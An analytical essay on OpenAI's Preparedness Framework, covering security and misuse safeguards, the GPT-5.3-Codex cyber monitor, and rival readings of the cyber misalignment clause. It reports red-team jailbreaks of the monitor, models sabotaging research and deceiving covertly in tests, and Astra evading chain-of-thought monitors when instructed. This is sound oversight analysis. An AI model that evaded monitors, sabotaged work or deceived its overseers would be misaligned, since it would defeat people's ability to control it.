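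OpenAI now tests each safeguard separately. Under the beta framework, it repeated its capability tests on the protected model, an approach it now calls flawed. A model that refuses every test question gets a low score, but that score is a poor guide to what happens once somebody finds a way around the refusals. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, found a good deal missing on security but said the new version had fixed the beta's "deeply confused" approach to misuse.

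### Security controls

The framework's appendix on safeguards is mostly illustrative, but OpenAI says it "will require" the appendix's security practices for High models. The company must keep an up-to-date account of who might attack its systems, including its own employees, and how. It must layer its defences, with physical security at data centres, separated networks and encryption, so that one failure does not expose the weights. Employees get only the access their jobs require, which OpenAI logs and reviews, and must use multi-factor authentication on managed devices. New code and suppliers go through security checks, and more than one person should approve changes to critical infrastructure. Staff watch for intrusions around the clock, and outside auditors check the controls regularly.

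Any large software company with valuable secrets should already be doing most of what is on the list. The list contains practices but no result that they must achieve, such as keeping the weights safe from a criminal gang or from a foreign intelligence service. A company could follow every practice and still be secure only against the gang, which is a much easier standard to meet. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* asked OpenAI to say which attackers it planned to withstand and which it did not, as Anthropic had done. It also recommended that the company report security incidents and plan for the option of much stronger protection.

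OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex did not fill this gap. Its section on security controls is two short paragraphs about access control, hardened infrastructure, limits on outgoing data, and monitoring. The section still refers to the weights "used to power ChatGPT agent", evidently because OpenAI carried over text from the earlier launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is more specific, and reports that OpenAI now encrypts Astra's checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and restricts access to them more tightly.

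### Safeguards against a misaligned model

For misalignment, OpenAI has to show that it has dealt with every plausible known route to severe harm. It can do this with one or more of five claims, each with its own kind of evidence:

- Lack of autonomous capability: the model cannot carry out the harmful task by itself, as shown by tests of long-range autonomy.
- Value alignment: the model avoids harm in unfamiliar situations without instructions to do so, and shows very few signs of deception or scheming. Testers look for situations in which it behaves badly, and OpenAI checks records of past use.
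- Instruction alignment: the model reliably follows instructions, even vague ones, and those instructions rule out severe harm. Lying to a user or trying to escape a container would count against this claim.
- System oversight: people and monitoring software catch harmful actions and stop them. Testers can play the part of a hostile agent, or train one, to see whether the monitors notice.
- System architecture: the model lacks the internet access, permissions or lasting memory that it would need. OpenAI can have the model attack a deliberately weakened copy of the controls, since a model that fails against that copy will probably fail against the real ones.

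Lack of autonomous capability is the easiest claim to make for a weak model because it requires no protection, but it stops being true as models improve. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested whether GPT-5.3-Codex could sabotage AI research when instructed to do so. The model scored 0.88 out of 1, up from 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex, and outperformed human practitioners. Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments based mainly on what a model cannot do. However, the tasks were short and did not test whether the model could hide its work under realistic monitoring. Apollo also found low but nonzero rates of covert deception, which is relevant to value alignment. The framework requires "sufficiently minimal" signs of misalignment, but OpenAI gave no numerical threshold.

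System oversight often relies on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. This works only while the written reasoning shows what the model is doing. OpenAI found Astra better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but also better at controlling its chain of thought. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded on sabotage tasks. A developer that combined claims about alignment and oversight would therefore have better evidence for Astra's alignment but worse evidence for its oversight.

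### Safeguards against misuse

For misuse, OpenAI again has to deal with every plausible known route to severe harm, and it can use any of three claims.

Robustness means that malicious users cannot get dangerous help from the model. OpenAI can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, or can remove dangerous knowledge from it. It can then measure how much effort testers need to find a jailbreak, a way of getting past the protections. Usage monitoring means that if the model does help, software and human reviewers notice the abuse and stop it before the harm grows too large. The evidence includes how often the monitors miss an attack and how quickly staff respond. Trust-based access means that the people who can use the capability will not misuse it. OpenAI can check identities, give customers different levels of access, and gradually open a model to larger groups.

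One good claim about safeguards can be enough for a given route to harm. For example, OpenAI could give a few vetted security firms a model that answers every dangerous question, or it could sell a model whose refusals sometimes fail, as long as its monitors catch attackers in time. This is sensible for cyber skills because a company testing its own network needs much the same help as an attacker.

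### The cyber safeguards on GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI relied on all three claims when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. It sorted cyber requests into three groups. Low-risk dual-use requests are for educational or ordinary security work that someone could conceivably misuse. High-risk dual-use requests involve advanced exploitation, large-scale scanning or automated searches for flaws, but no damage. Harmful actions include making malware, stealing passwords, and breaking into or damaging other people's systems.

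OpenAI trained the model to help with low-risk requests and refuse harmful ones. It is less clear about the requests in between. In one place it says the model completes dual-use requests, and in another that the model answers high-risk ones only as far as it can without giving dangerous details. In tests, the model followed the policy more often than GPT-5.2-Codex and slightly less often than GPT-5.2-Thinking.

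A two-stage monitor checks what users ask and what the model produces. A fast classifier picks out anything related to cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model assigns that material to one of the groups. OpenAI can then block an answer, send the conversation to a less capable model or investigate the account. It set the classifier to catch at least 90% of cyber content, and tested the reasoning model on difficult examples labelled by experts:

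| Material checked by the reasoning model | Recall: share of dangerous material that it flagged | Precision: share of its flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| User prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| Model responses | 88.8% | 24.1% |

The reasoning model missed about one dangerous response in nine, and about three in four of the responses it flagged were not dangerous. OpenAI accepted the false alarms to catch more attacks. The test included jailbreaks that had evaded an earlier version of the monitor, so recall on everyday traffic may well be higher. Precision could be higher or lower, because everyday traffic has fewer borderline cases, which would raise it, but also a much smaller share of real attacks, which would lower it.

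Responses that the classifier misses also never reach the reasoning model. If the classifier caught 90% of dangerous responses and the reasoning model caught 88.8% of those, the system would catch about 80%. The true figure may be higher, since a plainly dangerous request is usually easy to recognise as being about cybersecurity. OpenAI did not publish a combined result.

When the monitor flags a session, OpenAI can examine the account more closely, using human reviewers in some high-risk cases. It counts strikes against each account and may warn the user, restrict access to advanced cyber capabilities or ban the account. Businesses that offer the model to their own customers can attach an identifier to each customer, so OpenAI can act against a single abuser without cutting off the whole business.

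OpenAI also launched Trusted Access for Cyber, a program for companies and individuals who do legitimate security work, such as testing networks for weaknesses or analyzing malware. Members verify their identity to get help with high-risk dual-use tasks, and can lose that access if they keep asking for harmful actions. However, any logged-in user could use the advanced capabilities by default, without joining the program. OpenAI monitored this use and required identity verification only after a user frequently used high-risk functions. For new users, OpenAI therefore relied on refusals and monitoring to prevent misuse.

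### What the attacks on the monitor showed

OpenAI hired testers who spent 3,526 hours attacking the reasoning monitor in two campaigns. In one, testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests. They found six that worked on all six sample requests, about one every 230 hours, and fourteen that worked only partly. In the other, testers spent 2,151 hours looking for dangerous material that the monitor let through. Experts confirmed 132 such cases, about one every sixteen hours.

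OpenAI concluded that the monitor needed more work but that getting past it took a lot of effort. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, got past it with much less effort. In about ten hours, its testers developed a universal jailbreak that succeeded on 78% of a set of prohibited requests, with up to 200 attempts at each.

The Institute's result deserves more weight than the average from OpenAI's campaigns. OpenAI's threat model concerns sustained operations by capable attackers. In its campaigns, OpenAI observed that skilled teams found universal jailbreaks faster, while less skilled teams found none. An average over all testers therefore overstates the time a capable attacker would need. But an attacker who needs dozens of attempts at each request will set off many alarms, which account enforcement is meant to catch.

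OpenAI gave three main reasons for considering the risk "sufficiently minimized". New universal jailbreaks would be hard to find, users who found one would still face detection and enforcement, and OpenAI expected to learn of public jailbreaks through its bug bounty and fix them quickly.

These reasons overlap more than they seem to. Flags from the reasoning monitor trigger closer review of a session, and the testers designed their jailbreaks to get past that monitor. A reliable jailbreak therefore weakens both blocking and detection. Account enforcement helps most while an attacker is still experimenting. The bug bounty helps with jailbreaks that people report or publish, but a professional group would have good reason to keep an effective one secret.

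OpenAI acknowledged several remaining problems: reviewers overwhelmed by false alarms, criminals who obtain trusted access, banned users who return under new names, and experts who disagree about borderline cases. It also warned that an attacker might split a campaign into small steps that each look harmless, a danger it called under-studied. This is a serious gap in a system that classifies individual requests and answers, because OpenAI had itself found that frontier cyber risk is best judged by whole operations. Tracking each account over time closes part of the gap, but an attacker can use several accounts.

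### Biology, and what changed during 2026

OpenAI modelled the two-stage cyber monitor on the one it had built for biology when it launched ChatGPT agent, but it approaches access differently in the two areas. At the High level, OpenAI expects someone who wants a biological weapon to keep probing for dual-use information, so it tries to withhold that information from general users with "refusals, blocks, and bans". It worries less about a single answer that slips past one layer, because a novice would probably need tailored help at many steps and would risk detection at each one. This argument is weaker for cyber, because a skilled attacker may need only one working exploit.

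By September 2026, OpenAI was describing its biology and cyber protections as variations on a shared system. It tests the biology safeguards against three detailed scenarios, each with a different pathogen and attacker, and has shown the scenarios to selected outsiders for comment. Its cyber scenarios include a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions of dollars.

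OpenAI had strengthened the cyber safeguards with each launch since February. With GPT-5.6 it added classifiers that check a model's internal activity for abuse, and with Astra it worked on the model's own refusals. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap may exaggerate the improvement, because the fixed set of jailbreak tests in Astra's system card uses attack prompts written to defeat earlier models, which naturally do worse on them. OpenAI tested both models without the classifiers that protect them in normal use.

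The larger change was in access. In February, any logged-in user could use the advanced capabilities of a model that OpenAI was treating as High. In September, OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later through a program called Daybreak Blue. Accounts that looked risky got a model that refused more requests. Astra is rated Critical, so its stricter terms don't show that OpenAI thought the February terms were too loose for a High model.

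OpenAI also extended misalignment monitoring to its customers, although the High tier in the cyber row requires misalignment safeguards only inside the company. The new system checks Astra's reasoning and actions whenever the model uses tools, and can stop tasks that appear unauthorised. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20% of compute.

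### How much risk is "sufficiently" little

The framework does not specify how much risk may remain once OpenAI has "sufficiently minimized" it, or how sure the Safety Advisory Group must be. The group has to be "confident", but two members could both follow the text while one might be confident with a one-in-a-hundred chance of catastrophe and the other only with one in a million.

The efficacy thresholds could supply the missing standard, since OpenAI has to choose one for each safeguard. But for GPT-5.3-Codex, the only accuracy target it published for the monitor was 90% for the classifier. The reasoning monitor caught 88.8% of dangerous responses in a hard test, but OpenAI did not say what rate it was aiming for. It also did not say how many universal jailbreaks would have blocked the launch, which went ahead despite six.

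OpenAI also says its examples of misuse and misalignment safeguards are not "a definitive checklist". It could leave out any one of them without breaking its policy if the group found the rest sufficient and the company's leadership agreed.

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) uses affordance theory to examine what the framework's text makes people do. Affordance theory studies the actions that an object makes possible, easy or unavoidable for its users. A speed bump strongly discourages fast driving, for example, and a locked gate refuses entry. The paper sorts each provision of the framework by whether it demands, requests, encourages, discourages, refuses or merely allows an action.

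They found that the framework calls for safeguards but does not require them, because the chief executive can overrule or bypass the Safety Advisory Group and the board does not have to step in. They also argued that, by dropping the Medium level, OpenAI encouraged the release of Medium-capability models without added safeguards.

Coggins and colleagues point out that the framework is materially just a PDF file, but that is true of every written policy, including strict ones. Their reading of the decision process is more persuasive because it rests on powers that OpenAI wrote into the text. Still, OpenAI can apply safeguards that the framework doesn't guarantee. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened protections, though nobody outside the company could have forced it to do so under the framework alone.

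There are good reasons to leave the choice of safeguards open. A model needs different protections depending on whether OpenAI sells access to it, gives it to a few trusted laboratories or publishes its weights. A fixed list of measures would go out of date, as fixed test scores do. A compulsory refusal rate could hurt defenders, because the easiest way to reach it is to refuse more requests of every kind. Nobody yet knows how to calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe as engineers calculate the chance of an engine failure. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases, which are structured arguments backed by evidence, an "aspirational north star". The paper acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult.

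Most of this supports flexibility about methods but gives OpenAI little reason to keep its targets private. The company could publish the efficacy threshold for each safeguard at launch, such as the number of hours a skilled team should need to find a universal jailbreak, and change the threshold for the next model if it proved wrong. Attackers would learn very little beyond what they can already learn from the published test results.

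### When a competitor has weaker safeguards

The framework's marginal-risk clause also lets OpenAI reduce the safeguards it requires in a capability area if a competitor releases a High or Critical model in that area without comparable safeguards. Such a release may increase the danger to the world whatever OpenAI does, so strict limits on OpenAI's own model may prevent less harm. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that reducing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger.

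Coggins and colleagues read the clause as encouraging OpenAI to tolerate more danger when others do, but given its conditions, the clause seems only to allow this. The requirement to stay safer than the competitor prevents one kind of race. If two developers both had this clause, neither could be less safe than the other. But the least careful developer, which may have no such clause, sets the level that everyone else has to beat, so a company only slightly safer than a reckless competitor would meet the requirement.

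The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but it is hard to apply. After one dangerous release, a second company can argue that its own model adds little, and a third can argue the same with more justification. Each might be right about its own model, but attackers would then have several models, and fixing one would no longer stop them.

Competitors' conduct can also affect a launch even if OpenAI does not invoke the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models and what is publicly known about their protections. This is part of the ordinary assessment, so the clause's conditions do not apply. OpenAI could therefore judge somewhat weaker safeguards sufficient because a competitor's model was already available, and it would have no adjustment to announce.

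## The "in conjunction with" clause and the ways to read it

Cybersecurity is the only Tracked Category in which OpenAI's main table requires safeguards against misalignment, but the text doesn't make clear what triggers them. A High cyber rating may be enough, or the model may also need to have long-range autonomy, the ability to act for long periods without human direction. The difference matters most when a model skilled at hacking is already in use inside the company and nobody has established how long it can act alone.

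Past practice gives little guidance on how to read the clause. The beta framework had only one sentence on alignment, which *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls "extremely frustrating". That sentence applied only to Critical risk, where OpenAI wanted dependable evidence that a model would not begin Critical-level tasks unless explicitly told to. Version 2 introduced misalignment safeguards for internal use. OpenAI did not treat any model as High in cyber until February 2026, so no earlier launch shows how the company understood the requirement.

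### Three passages in two tables

The first table in OpenAI's framework has a row for each tier of each Tracked Category. Its columns give the capability threshold, the "associated risk of severe harm" and the "risk-specific safeguard guidelines".

In the High cyber row, the threshold column contains nothing about long-range autonomy. The risk column describes a larger volume of existing kinds of attack and a danger to OpenAI's own controls. A model that could get past sandboxes or monitoring might, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", leave the company unable to track or reduce any of the other risks.

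The safeguards column of the same row requires misalignment safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment," with no condition about autonomy. The column refers to the appendix containing the five misalignment claims.

The remaining passage is in the next table, which lists a "potential response" for each Research Category. For long-range autonomy, the response is to require a "misalignment" safeguards report if a model has High or Critical capabilities in any Tracked Category. That would include biology and AI self-improvement, for which the first table requires no misalignment safeguards.

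These passages support at least four readings:

- Cyber-alone: a High cyber rating triggers the misalignment safeguards, whatever the model's autonomy.
- Two-part: the safeguards apply only if the model is High in cyber and also has long-range autonomy.
- Always-report: a High cyber rating always obliges OpenAI to make a documented case about misalignment, and lack of autonomy is one argument it may use there.
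- Any-category: long-range autonomy together with a High rating in any Tracked Category, biology included, triggers a misalignment report.

The first three readings are competing interpretations of the cyber row. The any-category reading is based on a different table, so it can be combined with any of them.

### The case for High cyber alone

The cyber-alone reading follows the literal text of the safeguards column. That column already sets conditions, with misuse safeguards for external deployment and misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. If OpenAI had wanted a condition about autonomy, this column was the obvious place to put it.

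Other parts of the framework also tie safeguards to thresholds. OpenAI introduces the table as a breakdown of thresholds, risks and "safeguards for those thresholds", and requires any system that crosses a High threshold to have effective safeguards before deployment. On this view, the risk column gives the reason for a safeguard but doesn't determine when it applies. OpenAI treats the biology row this way. The risk there is more frequent terror attacks by non-state groups, but OpenAI applies the safeguards without waiting to find such a group.

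This reading can require protection against something that cannot happen. A model might examine one file of code at a time, write a working exploit for any serious flaw it finds, and then stop. It could well be High in cyber, since automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws is enough. But if it cannot pursue a goal for more than a few minutes, it is unlikely to be able to escape its sandbox and covertly disable OpenAI's monitoring. Under the cyber-alone reading, OpenAI would still need misalignment safeguards before large numbers of its engineers used the model.

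That result has some justification, because someone could connect the model to software that keeps restarting it and feeds it the next file, which might let it act for much longer. OpenAI treats any single test as a lower bound on capability for this sort of reason. But under the cyber-alone reading, the model's limits don't count even when there is good evidence for them.

### The case for requiring both

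The two-part reading starts from the term "risk-specific" in the heading of the safeguards column. Only one sentence in the cyber row explains why a High model would need misalignment safeguards, and it opens with "in conjunction with". Without autonomy, the danger described in that sentence does not arise, so a safeguard against it would be unnecessary.

This reading fits the way OpenAI chooses safeguards, by listing the plausible routes to the associated harm. If the harm needs an autonomous model and the model is not autonomous, the list is empty. The appendix on misalignment similarly opens with the risks that arise when models can "autonomously execute a severe harm".

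But if the risk column sets conditions, it sets more than one. The same sentence describes models "that could bypass OpenAI's technical safeguards", and a model can be High in cyber without being able to do that. To be consistent, this reading would need three conditions: a High cyber rating, long-range autonomy, and the ability to get past OpenAI's own sandboxes or monitors. The two-part reading treats one phrase as a condition and the other as description, and nothing in the table supports that choice.

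The second table raises another problem for the two-part reading. OpenAI wrote there that as the autonomy category matured, it would decide how autonomy should influence its governance, "including setting internal and external deployment safeguards milestones". It would be odd to leave that decision for later if autonomy already determined whether a High cyber model needed safeguards inside the company. OpenAI had also made autonomy a Research Category because the threat models for it were not mature enough for a Tracked Category. The two-part reading makes a firm requirement depend on a capability for which OpenAI had declined to set a threshold.

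Under this reading, OpenAI could also rarely use one of the five misalignment claims, lack of autonomous capability, because it would need misalignment safeguards only for models that have long-range autonomy. Lawyers usually avoid interpretations that make part of a text pointless, and the same caution seems sensible here. The claim would still have some use because OpenAI has to address each route to harm separately, and a model might be able to run a cyberattack alone but be unable to sabotage a research program for months without anyone noticing. Even so, it is strange to list lack of autonomy first among the claims if OpenAI never has to make them for models without autonomy.

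Finally, the two conditions partly overlap. OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy uses a cyberattack as its example, and one of the two routes to a High cyber rating is automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. A model that qualifies by this route nearly meets the definition of autonomy too, so the extra condition would mostly exclude models that qualify by the other route, finding and exploiting flaws. However, the definition of autonomy also expects a model to deceive people when an attack depends on it, which an automated operation may not involve.

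### A report in every case

The always-report reading relies on the cyber row's cross-reference to the appendix. The row requires safeguards "meeting High standard against misalignment", and the appendix sets out that standard. OpenAI can meet it with one or more of the five claims, including lack of autonomous capability.

On this reading, a High cyber rating would require OpenAI to write down why a misaligned version of the model could not do severe harm, and the Safety Advisory Group would have to find the argument sufficient. The argument would depend on the model's autonomy. It could be short for the model that reads one file at a time, but for an agent that works for days, OpenAI would need to rely on alignment, oversight or restricted access.

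Under this reading, each passage about cyber has a purpose. The phrase in the risk column describes the danger the report must address, the safeguards column determines when OpenAI has to write the report, and the claim about autonomy makes the requirement easy to meet for weak models.

One objection is that "safeguards" ordinarily means protective measures, and a model's inability to do harm is not a measure. OpenAI seems to recognise this in the appendix, where it marks the safeguards for this claim as "not applicable" because the claim involves testing a capability. A supporter of the cyber-alone reading could therefore insist on real protections such as monitoring. But OpenAI also says in the appendix that any one of the five claims can be enough for a given route to harm, so this stricter view conflicts with the standard cited in the row.

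The other objection is that the appendix is illustrative, and OpenAI warns that many of the techniques in it need more research. This weakens any argument based on the details of its tables, but has less effect on arguments based on the five claims, which OpenAI also lists in the main text.

The always-report reading fits the document best. It doesn't require carrying over a condition from another column, and it avoids imposing heavy protections on models that OpenAI can show to be harmless. The two-part reading is possible, but it requires explaining away more of the text.

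### Autonomy in any category

The any-category reading depends on what "potential response" means in the second table. It may mean a response that OpenAI will make if it finds the capability in a model, as the neighbouring rows suggest. For models that undermine safeguards, OpenAI would require a safeguards case that holds up against the "discovered capability and/or propensity". For models that deliberately underperform on tests, it would find a way to test them that overcomes this. Both responses assume that somebody has already observed the behaviour. By analogy, OpenAI would require a misalignment report once a model had long-range autonomy and a High rating in some Tracked Category.

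Parts of the appendix support reading the rule as covering more than cyber. OpenAI writes that "several" of the Tracked Category capabilities are dangerous when a model can act by itself, and it offers its misalignment safeguards as examples for High capability in any Tracked Category.

A plausible threat also supports such a rule. A model cannot physically grow a pathogen, but one with High biological skills and long-range autonomy might order materials and persuade somebody to do the laboratory work. OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy includes successful social engineering, or manipulating people into doing what the attacker needs. A rule for every category would also close the gap in the self-improvement row.

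"Potential" could instead mean that OpenAI was considering the response but had not adopted it. Its plan to make decisions later supports this reading, as does the first table, which lists the High safeguards for biology and self-improvement in detail without any for misalignment. If OpenAI had already adopted the any-category rule, those two rows would be misleading on their own.

The sentence in the second table also leaves readers to infer part of the rule, because it does not mention autonomy. Read literally, and without the category name beside it, the sentence would require a misalignment report for every High model. That would have included ChatGPT agent in July 2025 because of its biology rating alone. Hardly anyone would read it that way, because the sentence would then have no connection to the row it is in.

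If the any-category response were binding, it would also weaken the case for the two-part reading of the cyber row. A model with long-range autonomy and a High cyber rating would already need a misalignment report, so the cyber row would add very little. A defender of the two-part reading could reasonably reply that the any-category response is only potential, and that the cyber row makes it a requirement in one category. But anyone who makes that reply has to accept that the any-category response is not binding.

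### What each reading demands

The table applies the readings to five models that OpenAI wants to use widely inside the company. "Nothing" means the model triggers no misalignment requirement. The choice of reading does not affect security controls or misuse safeguards.

| Model | Cyber-alone | Two-part | Always-report | Any-category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High cyber, has autonomy | Safeguards | Safeguards | Report, using claims other than lack of autonomy | Report |
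| High cyber, tests show no autonomy | Safeguards | Nothing | Report, which can rest on lack of autonomy | Nothing |
| High cyber, autonomy unknown | Safeguards | Depends on who must prove what | Report, using other claims until tests can show a lack of autonomy | Depends on who must prove what |
| High biology only, has autonomy | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Report |
| High biology only, autonomy unknown | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Depends on who must prove what |

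All four readings require some action in only one case, when a model has both High cyber skills and autonomy. They differ over a model that OpenAI has tested and found to lack autonomy, but the practical stakes are fairly low because, if the tests are good, the model is probably not much of a threat to OpenAI's controls, and the report would be brief.

The cases where a model's autonomy is unknown matter more. Under the cyber-alone and always-report readings, not knowing delays nothing, because the cyber rating has already triggered the requirement. Under the two-part reading, OpenAI could apply the safeguards until it has ruled autonomy out, or leave them off until it has found autonomy, and the framework has no rule for choosing between these.

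GPT-5.3-Codex was such a case. OpenAI treated the model as High in cyber because it could not rule that out. On autonomy, it wrote that it did "not yet have evidence" that the model had the capability a serious internal incident would require. These two standards of proof favour opposite outcomes when the evidence is thin. OpenAI also acknowledged that it lacked robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies. If it had asked whether it could rule autonomy out, as it had for cyber, the answer would very likely have been no, since it had just said that it could not rule out the automation of end-to-end cyber operations.

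The always-report reading would have made the launch harder, though perhaps not impossible. OpenAI lacked the robust tests that would best support a claim of no autonomy. It monitored its employees' use of its Codex models, but only asynchronously, after the activity had taken place. OpenAI accepted that this could not prevent harm in the way a Safeguards Report for internal deployment would require, though it did think the monitoring gave some sign that the model had a low propensity for misalignment. A report would therefore have had to depend mainly on the model's alignment or on limits on its access inside the company.

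### From "not clear" to "ambiguous"

AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, pointed out the problem when version 2 came out in April 2025. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* said that a High cyber rating "probably" triggered misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. A footnote added that the safeguards might apply only if the model also had long-range autonomy, and that this was "not clear".

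In another footnote, on the second table, AI Lab Watch raised the possibility that autonomy plus a High rating in any category would lead to some action on misalignment, but found this confusing because the responses were only potential. It also mentioned the claim about lack of autonomy, on which the always-report reading depends, but didn't treat it as a separate interpretation. Overall, AI Lab Watch leaned towards the cyber-alone reading, concluding that only cyber capabilities "clearly" triggered the new protections.

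The essay also identified a practical problem. OpenAI promises to publish its capability tests at major deployments for each Tracked Category, but not for the Research Categories. If safeguards depend on autonomy, which is a Research Category, outsiders may have no results to check the decision against. OpenAI also promises to share summaries of its autonomy research, but that promise is weaker and isn't tied to any launch.

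OpenAI addressed the wording in a note in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card on 5 February 2026. It wrote that it had "recently realized" that the text was "ambiguous" and could give the impression that any internal deployment of a High cyber model required safeguards, whatever the model's autonomy. OpenAI intended the two-part reading, in which a model needs safeguards when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. It promised to make this more explicit in future versions of the framework.

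The note deserves some weight. OpenAI wrote the framework and is in the best position to know what it meant, and the words it relied on had been in the document since April 2025. It also drew attention to a problem it could have left alone. But it published the explanation on the day it released the first model the requirement could affect, and it chose the least demanding reading. An explanation issued in 2025, before any launch depended on it, would have been better evidence of what OpenAI originally intended. Critics of the launch later alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by failing to follow its own framework.

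In the note, OpenAI presented a choice between the cyber-alone and two-part readings and did not discuss the always-report reading. Under that reading, it could have kept its view that autonomy is essential to the danger, but would still have had to document that the model lacked it. OpenAI also did not mention biology or the response in the second table. That omission made no difference for GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI was treating as High in both biology and cyber. It does matter for the models between July 2025 and February 2026 that OpenAI treated as High in biology but not in cyber.

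The system card's account of the danger also introduced "propensity". In its example, a model with a propensity to escape or sabotage research could succeed if it had High cyber skills and abilities such as long-range autonomy. A tendency to misbehave is plainly part of the danger, but the framework treats evidence of good behaviour as support for a claim within the case for a model's safety, not as a reason to skip that case. If OpenAI made propensity a further condition, as it now does with autonomy, a developer could avoid the requirement by citing the evidence that the requirement exists to examine. OpenAI did not do this in its note, which named only cyber capability and autonomy as conditions.

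### Who settles an unclear trigger

Under Version 2, the Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. That rule did not help with GPT-5.3-Codex, which the framework clearly covered. The doubt was about which safeguards followed, and OpenAI names nobody to settle that question.

The Safety Advisory Group oversees adherence to the framework and the chief executive has the final word, so together they could presumably decide what an unclear passage means. But OpenAI did not say who had decided what the clause meant.

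The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed amendments to the framework and makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership then decides. An interpretation can change OpenAI's obligations just as much as an amendment, but the framework has no procedure for making one. OpenAI published its interpretation of the "in conjunction with" clause, though the framework did not require it to.

Employees can report possible violations or raise concerns about how OpenAI applies the framework, and the company promises to investigate. This is useful when someone has ignored a clear rule, but if the rule is unclear, the investigator first has to decide what it means, and may well ask the people whose decision prompted the complaint.

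A revised text would resolve the matter, and OpenAI has said that it will review the framework at least once a year. Six months after the note, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still said that the company "will evolve" the framework. When OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September, it linked to the announcement of version 2 as its current framework.

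### What counts as "large-scale"

The misalignment requirement applies to "large-scale internal deployment", a second unclear term. OpenAI does not define "large-scale", which could refer to the number of employees who use a model, the number of copies running at once, the amount of computing power, or how much of the company's work depends on the model.

These measures can give different answers. Suppose ten researchers run five thousand copies of an agent on OpenAI's training systems, while three thousand other employees use the same model to answer questions in a chat window with no tools. The chat use is larger if we count people, but the research use is larger if we count copies that can take actions. Counting those copies is a better guide to the danger, because the model can do little in the chat window except talk.

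Some limit of this kind makes sense because researchers have to run a model to find out whether it is dangerous, and OpenAI could hardly finish a full set of safeguards before the first experiment. Scale also affects risk, since more copies have more chances to do harm and people can review a smaller share of the copies' actions. But the danger in the cyber row is that a model gets past OpenAI's controls, which one copy with the right access could do. A small deployment on the servers that run the monitoring software may be more dangerous than a large one elsewhere.

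The meaning of "deployment" is also unclear. A model can act through tools while OpenAI is still training or testing it, before any employee uses it for ordinary work. In its August 2026 account, OpenAI listed internal deployments separately from training runs and described both as high-risk because they can combine advanced capabilities with access to tools and sensitive systems. If training does not count as deployment, the requirement in the cyber row does not cover it, even though OpenAI considers it high-risk.

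OpenAI did not use the term "large-scale" to argue that GPT-5.3-Codex was exempt. By February 2026 its monitoring covered all internal use of Codex through standard software, which suggests that the use was extensive. In its note on the wording, OpenAI dropped "large-scale" and referred to "any internal deployment". The any-category response in the second table would also apply to a deployment of any size.

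The monitoring rules that OpenAI announced in August 2026 avoid both unclear terms. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement-learning training and all evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, the requirement covers every use with tools. Before a run begins, staff can check whether the model has tools without measuring its autonomy or deciding how large a deployment is. The rules cover only monitoring, so they do not replace the wider case about misalignment that the framework calls for.

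## How long-range autonomy is defined and measured

If some misalignment safeguards depend on long-range autonomy, OpenAI needs a way to tell whether a model has it. The Preparedness Framework defines it in one sentence as the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, enough to "realize a 'High' threat model", without human direction. OpenAI's example is a cyberattack, including successful social engineering where the attack needs it.

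### A definition that leans on the High tier

OpenAI does not specify how long the sequence of actions must be. The length depends on the harm, because the model has to keep acting until it has done what the threat model describes. An intrusion might take a few days. Growing and releasing a pathogen would take months, and the model would have to persuade suppliers and laboratory workers to help. A model could therefore be autonomous enough for one High threat and far from autonomous enough for another, but OpenAI uses a single definition for both.

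The definition also excludes much of what people ordinarily call autonomy. A model that spends three weeks writing accounting software without help does not have long-range autonomy in OpenAI's sense if it could not carry out an attack in the same way.

This means the two conditions in the cyber clause are not independent. A model can't carry out a High threat by itself without the dangerous skills that threat requires, so a model with long-range autonomy should already be High in some Tracked Category. If the skill is hacking, "High cyber and long-range autonomy" is nearly equivalent to long-range autonomy alone. The cyber rating adds a requirement only when the model's autonomy is in another area, such as biology.

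Evaluators can't test hacking and persistence on harmless work separately and then combine the results. A model might complete a week-long software project and a difficult exploit that takes an hour, yet be unable to run a week-long intrusion, where a mistake can alert the defenders.

The definition of autonomy is also circular, because OpenAI defines it by reference to High threats, and one of the dangers in the High cyber row arises only in conjunction with autonomy. Using the row's other danger, a larger volume of ordinary cyberattacks, avoids the circularity and is probably what OpenAI had in mind. But attacking a stranger's network is a different task from getting past OpenAI's own monitoring. A model working inside the company starts with access and credentials, and might need to disable only one service. It could do the damage that the clause is about without having long-range autonomy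 as defined.

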